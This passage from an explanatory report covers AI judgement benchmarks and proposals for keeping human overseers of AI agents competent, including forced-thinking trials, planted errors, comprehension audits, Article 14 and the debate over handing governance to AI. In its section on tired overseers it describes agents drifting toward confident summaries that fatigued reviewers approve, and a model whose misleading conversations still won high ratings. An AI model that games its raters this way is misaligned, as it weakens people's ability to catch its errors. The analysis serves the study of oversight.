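On these benchmarks, AI does well where results provide a clear score and poorly where the only standard is people's opinion, which is roughly what Step 1 predicts. The way companies build forecasting bots also fits Christiano's explanation for this pattern. The Hindustan Times reports that developers give a bot only the information available before a past event, check how well it predicts the outcome, then change its instructions and try again. They can repeat this on the same questions as often as they like. Nobody can do this for research proposals that no one has carried out, let alone for the question of which society people would want in fifty years.

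But the comparison has other explanations. The forecasting bots may have done better because they did more work. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with a company that builds such bots, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that bots make up for it with speed and can do a week of human research in half an hour. In *TASTE*, by contrast, the models could not search the web and wrote fairly little before choosing. One reader commented that neither the models nor the researchers, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal, had enough time to form a considered opinion. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent, but it didn't reliably help the other models tested.

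The low scores may also be partly due to the standard used. *TASTE* marks models against researchers' judgments, but it has no way to show that the researchers are wrong, as events can with a forecaster. A model that recognised good research better than they did would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The scores may therefore partly reflect how little anyone knows about which safety research will work. That would still be a problem for scalable oversight, because developers would have no reliable way to choose a good AI judge.

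A third possibility is that AI will also get better at the harder kind of judgement, but later. In the spring of 2025 the forecasting bots were 20 points behind, and within a year they had almost caught up, so a gap in AI's judgement today may not last. However, the bots improved on questions whose answers were soon known. *TASTE* scores have shown no similar rise so far, though three months is too short to establish a trend.

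Researchers could start to separate these explanations by funding a random selection of the proposals in *TASTE*, including some that its researchers disliked. After a few years, new experts who didn't know the original scores could judge which projects had been useful. If the models' choices turned out well, the original standard was the problem. Forecasting tournaments could also include questions that take one, three and ten years to resolve. If bots match people on questions about next month but fall behind on those about the next decade, step 1 would look stronger, particularly if giving the bots more time and information didn't close the gap. The ten-year questions wouldn't resolve until the late 2030s, and developers have to decide how far to rely on AI judges long before then.

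## Rules and practices meant to preserve understanding

An AI critic can point out a fault, but someone still has to decide whether to believe it. Several researchers have proposed ways to keep people able to make that decision, including compulsory practice, examinations and legal duties, but few of these have been properly tested.

### Tired overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent working on a long task asks its user to approve one plan or action after another, and produces material faster than anyone can read it. After many uneventful approvals, people stop looking closely. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them, training will favour whatever a tired person finds easy to approve, such as a confident summary or a simplified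 plan. The next version then gives its overseers even less to examine.

Suppose an agent can present its plans either in full or as a smooth summary. Overseers approve 80 per cent of the full plans, whether they are alert or tired. They approve 70 per cent of the summaries when alert, because they wonder what is missing, and 95 per cent when tired. With these invented numbers, summaries win more approval than full plans once tired overseers make more than 40 per cent of the decisions, and training then pushes the agent towards summaries.

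If human raters' judgement became worse in absolute terms, the system would then learn from that worse judgement. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

They call the loop potential, and nobody has yet observed all of it. Parts of it have some support. For example, Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow an agent through several rounds of training and check whether its style shifted toward what tired overseers preferred. Developers increasingly train on ratings from other AI systems, which don't get tired. That would weaken the loop, but it would also remove people as a source of correction.

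Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, and recommend using several together. The main ones are:

- Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output. Someone who misses them takes a break, moves to other work or retrains.
- People rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- Experts regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that an organisation always has somebody who understands it.

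Planted errors would also give people some of the practice that Bainbridge pointed out they lose when a machine is reliable. But overseers might learn to spot the planted errors and still miss the kinds nobody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to monitor staff. If pay depended on catching planted errors, the catch rate would become a target and a less reliable measure of attention.

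### Trials of forced thinking

Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's is one of the few remedies researchers have tested. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These designs, which interrupt people to make them think, are called cognitive forcing functions.

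| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first more than tripled their share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. It did not improve results overall. The figures imply that people who had to think first did about five percentage points worse than the explanation group when the AI was right. The method therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than doubting a right one. Having people choose an answer first did not work detectably better than having them wait or click.

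People found the forced designs more complex and liked them slightly less on average (3.62 out of 5, versus 3.78), though chance could explain that difference in liking. But the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore choose one that let more errors through.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts in a setting closer to an AI agent's work. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group was prompted to identify the plan's assumptions, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group had no prompt.

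The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. The difference was statistically significant against the what-if group but not against the group with no prompt. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that accurate feedback was less likely when people looked for assumptions than when they had no prompt. The two results appear to conflict, but the paper describes them as consistent, so one of them may contain a mistake. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although the people who used it accepted the most faulty plans.

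### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for its user to assess, while an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt before the agents change again.

The comparison with search engines is stronger than some of the evidence cited for decline, including Kosmyna and colleagues' disputed brain recordings. People can also adapt quickly in the right conditions. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught far more silent faults after they learned which of their earlier programs were wrong. This suggests that adaptation depends heavily on whether people find out about their mistakes, which planted errors would help them do.

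Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did, can't shorten a shift or stop an employer from rewarding speed. An explanation also helps only if somebody examines it. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had explanations but found the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong. Some people nonetheless expect better tools to solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their own remedies include automatic checks and interfaces that group related actions for review.

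Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown how to make AI reliably do what people want. A way to do this might make close oversight unnecessary, but they doubt that training on human ratings will provide one if the raters are no longer paying attention.

### How much an overseer needs to know

Nobody can understand everything an agent does, so a rule about understanding needs to set a minimum level. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone who meets it can find flaws in an answer that sounds plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task should stop or go to somebody else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for lacking another.

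The threshold depends on the job and doesn't require people to do all the work by hand. A doctor may use AI for diagnosis but should still be able to work out which illnesses are plausible and notice contradictions in a patient's records. A hospital could test this by having the doctor review records with planted errors, without using AI. If staff fail and nothing changes, they remain overseers mainly to take the blame. Lin and colleagues say the institution should change how these staff work with AI, change their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

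Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they have not measured that threshold. In a small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent faults that people fixed rose steadily with their skill, which looks more like a gradual change. An institution could still set a pass mark, as driving examiners do, but it would have to decide how many missed faults to accept.

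Lin and colleagues also warn that people who are asked the same question before every decision can learn to give a stock reply, especially if their employer rewards speed. They therefore recommend saving prompts to think for work that is new, uncertain or high-stakes. The trials of forced thinking took each person an hour or less, which is too short to show whether replies become routine.

### Comprehension audits

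Bodkin and colleagues would make understanding a condition for continuing AI research. Their code review data are only indirect evidence of what people understand. In a comprehension audit, independent experts would question people directly about their understanding.

Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. They would then call the team in at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. No one person would need to know everything, but somebody would have to understand each important aspect.

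The audits require a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers often can't. This makes the standard achievable, but it leaves out much of what worries Christiano, since a team could understand its training code perfectly and still not know what the model had learned.

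If a team failed, it would have to stop developing that work. The company would also have to pause the release of any system that depended on it, even for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release systems and force it to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues want these consequences to fall on the organisation, without disciplinary action against individuals.

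Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding from a fairly small sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, each random audit has a 75 per cent chance of choosing one that would pass. The chance of choosing 17 such contributions in a row is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8 per cent, so 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer failures are harder to find:

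| Contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |

This assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the first row. A single failure would be weak evidence of a widespread problem, since auditors would probably find one in 17 audits even if only 5 per cent of contributions would fail an audit.

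A team might try to cram before an audit. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make this harder, and auditors would look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. A team that crammed successfully would at least understand its work afterwards, but the auditors would have missed that nobody understood it at the time of approval.

No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with 22, which two auditors could complete in about three months. They estimate the audits would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting giving the auditors access and training. That is little time for a leading AI company, though few people outside such companies have the necessary expertise.

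The pilot would not stop any work. If the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at detecting ignorance. To help tell which, the auditors could also examine a few researchers who had never worked on the contribution, since they should fail a good audit.

Competition may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A company that stopped work after a failed audit would fall behind rivals that had never held one, so it would be tempted to choose lenient auditors or lower the standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has committed to having them test what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be an outside rule that binds all competitors.

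### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Ordinary software development and AI research are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 generally wouldn't cover the work that comprehension audits would examine.

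Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much overseers must understand. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it each time. For example, automation bias led participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study to miss most of the silent faults despite a warning. Inspectors can confirm that a system has a stop button much more easily than they can confirm that someone will know when to press it.

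Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight may sometimes be beyond what any person can do. Poorly designed oversight can then create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They still want human oversight, but they would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they would divide the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct individual reports, a developer could watch for a gradual loss of accuracy, and a compliance officer could order the developer to retrain the system. Together they could catch problems that none of them would notice alone, unless they all relied on the same misleading information.

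### Reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already test the people who oversee their machines. In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a nuclear power reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires passing a written examination and a practical test. Licensed operators then take a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Those who spend too few shifts at the controls must work under supervision before they can resume the job.

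This is close to what Lin and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues propose, and it shows that a regulator can make a person's understanding a condition for running a dangerous machine. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI lacks the well-understood theory that nuclear engineering rests on. Reactors also change slowly, so examiners can use what they learned last year, whereas auditors at an AI company would have to study each new piece of research.

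Airlines rely partly on regular practice to maintain pilots' skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. It isn't obvious which skills need practice most. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If programmers are similar, they may benefit more from working out why a program failed than from writing routine code by hand.

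Nobody knows how much practice the overseers of AI would need. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, estimated the effect of practice on skill with a simulation calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Simulated workers who had to do 20 per cent of the work themselves retained 92 per cent more skill than those in the baseline simulation. Occasional AI failures also helped them stay capable, which supports the case for planted errors. But by assumption, skill in the simulation grows with practice and fades without it, so some benefit was guaranteed. Establishing the size of that benefit would require a trial in real workplaces.

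Practice also takes time away from other work, and an employer that requires it may lose business to one that doesn't. Regulators can require practice for every operator of a reactor or airliner, and serious accidents remind the public why it matters. The slow failures in Christiano's argument might never remind people in this way.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All these measures are based on the assumption that people should stay in charge. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, as Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that people would,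 and should, safely hand over authority. Anthropic disputed this account of its views.

Because the sources were anonymous, the public has heard the case for a handover mostly from people who don't endorse it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He added that people don't always think it's good, though some do.

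Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman also called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control "a terrible sales pitch".

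Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 25 November that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

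Amodei distinguished governing society from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thought automating tasks would save many lives in some areas but might not be worth it in others. In an interview with *The New York Times* in February, he had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving, but fits less well if he also meant decisions about how to govern.

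This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions. Suppose a government uses AI to draft a law, predict its effects and report on whether it worked, and ministers approve each stage. The AI only performs tasks and the ministers formally make every decision, but they may have no independent way to judge any of it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that democratic approval of an AI governor becomes nominal when citizens can't meaningfully challenge what it does. The same problem could arise without anyone appointing an AI to govern.

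The public argument was mostly about who should have authority, and much less about how well they would need to understand what they approved. Amodei came closest to addressing understanding when he wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". According to The Straits Times, the company had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. A comprehension audit could test how well Anthropic's staff understand that code.
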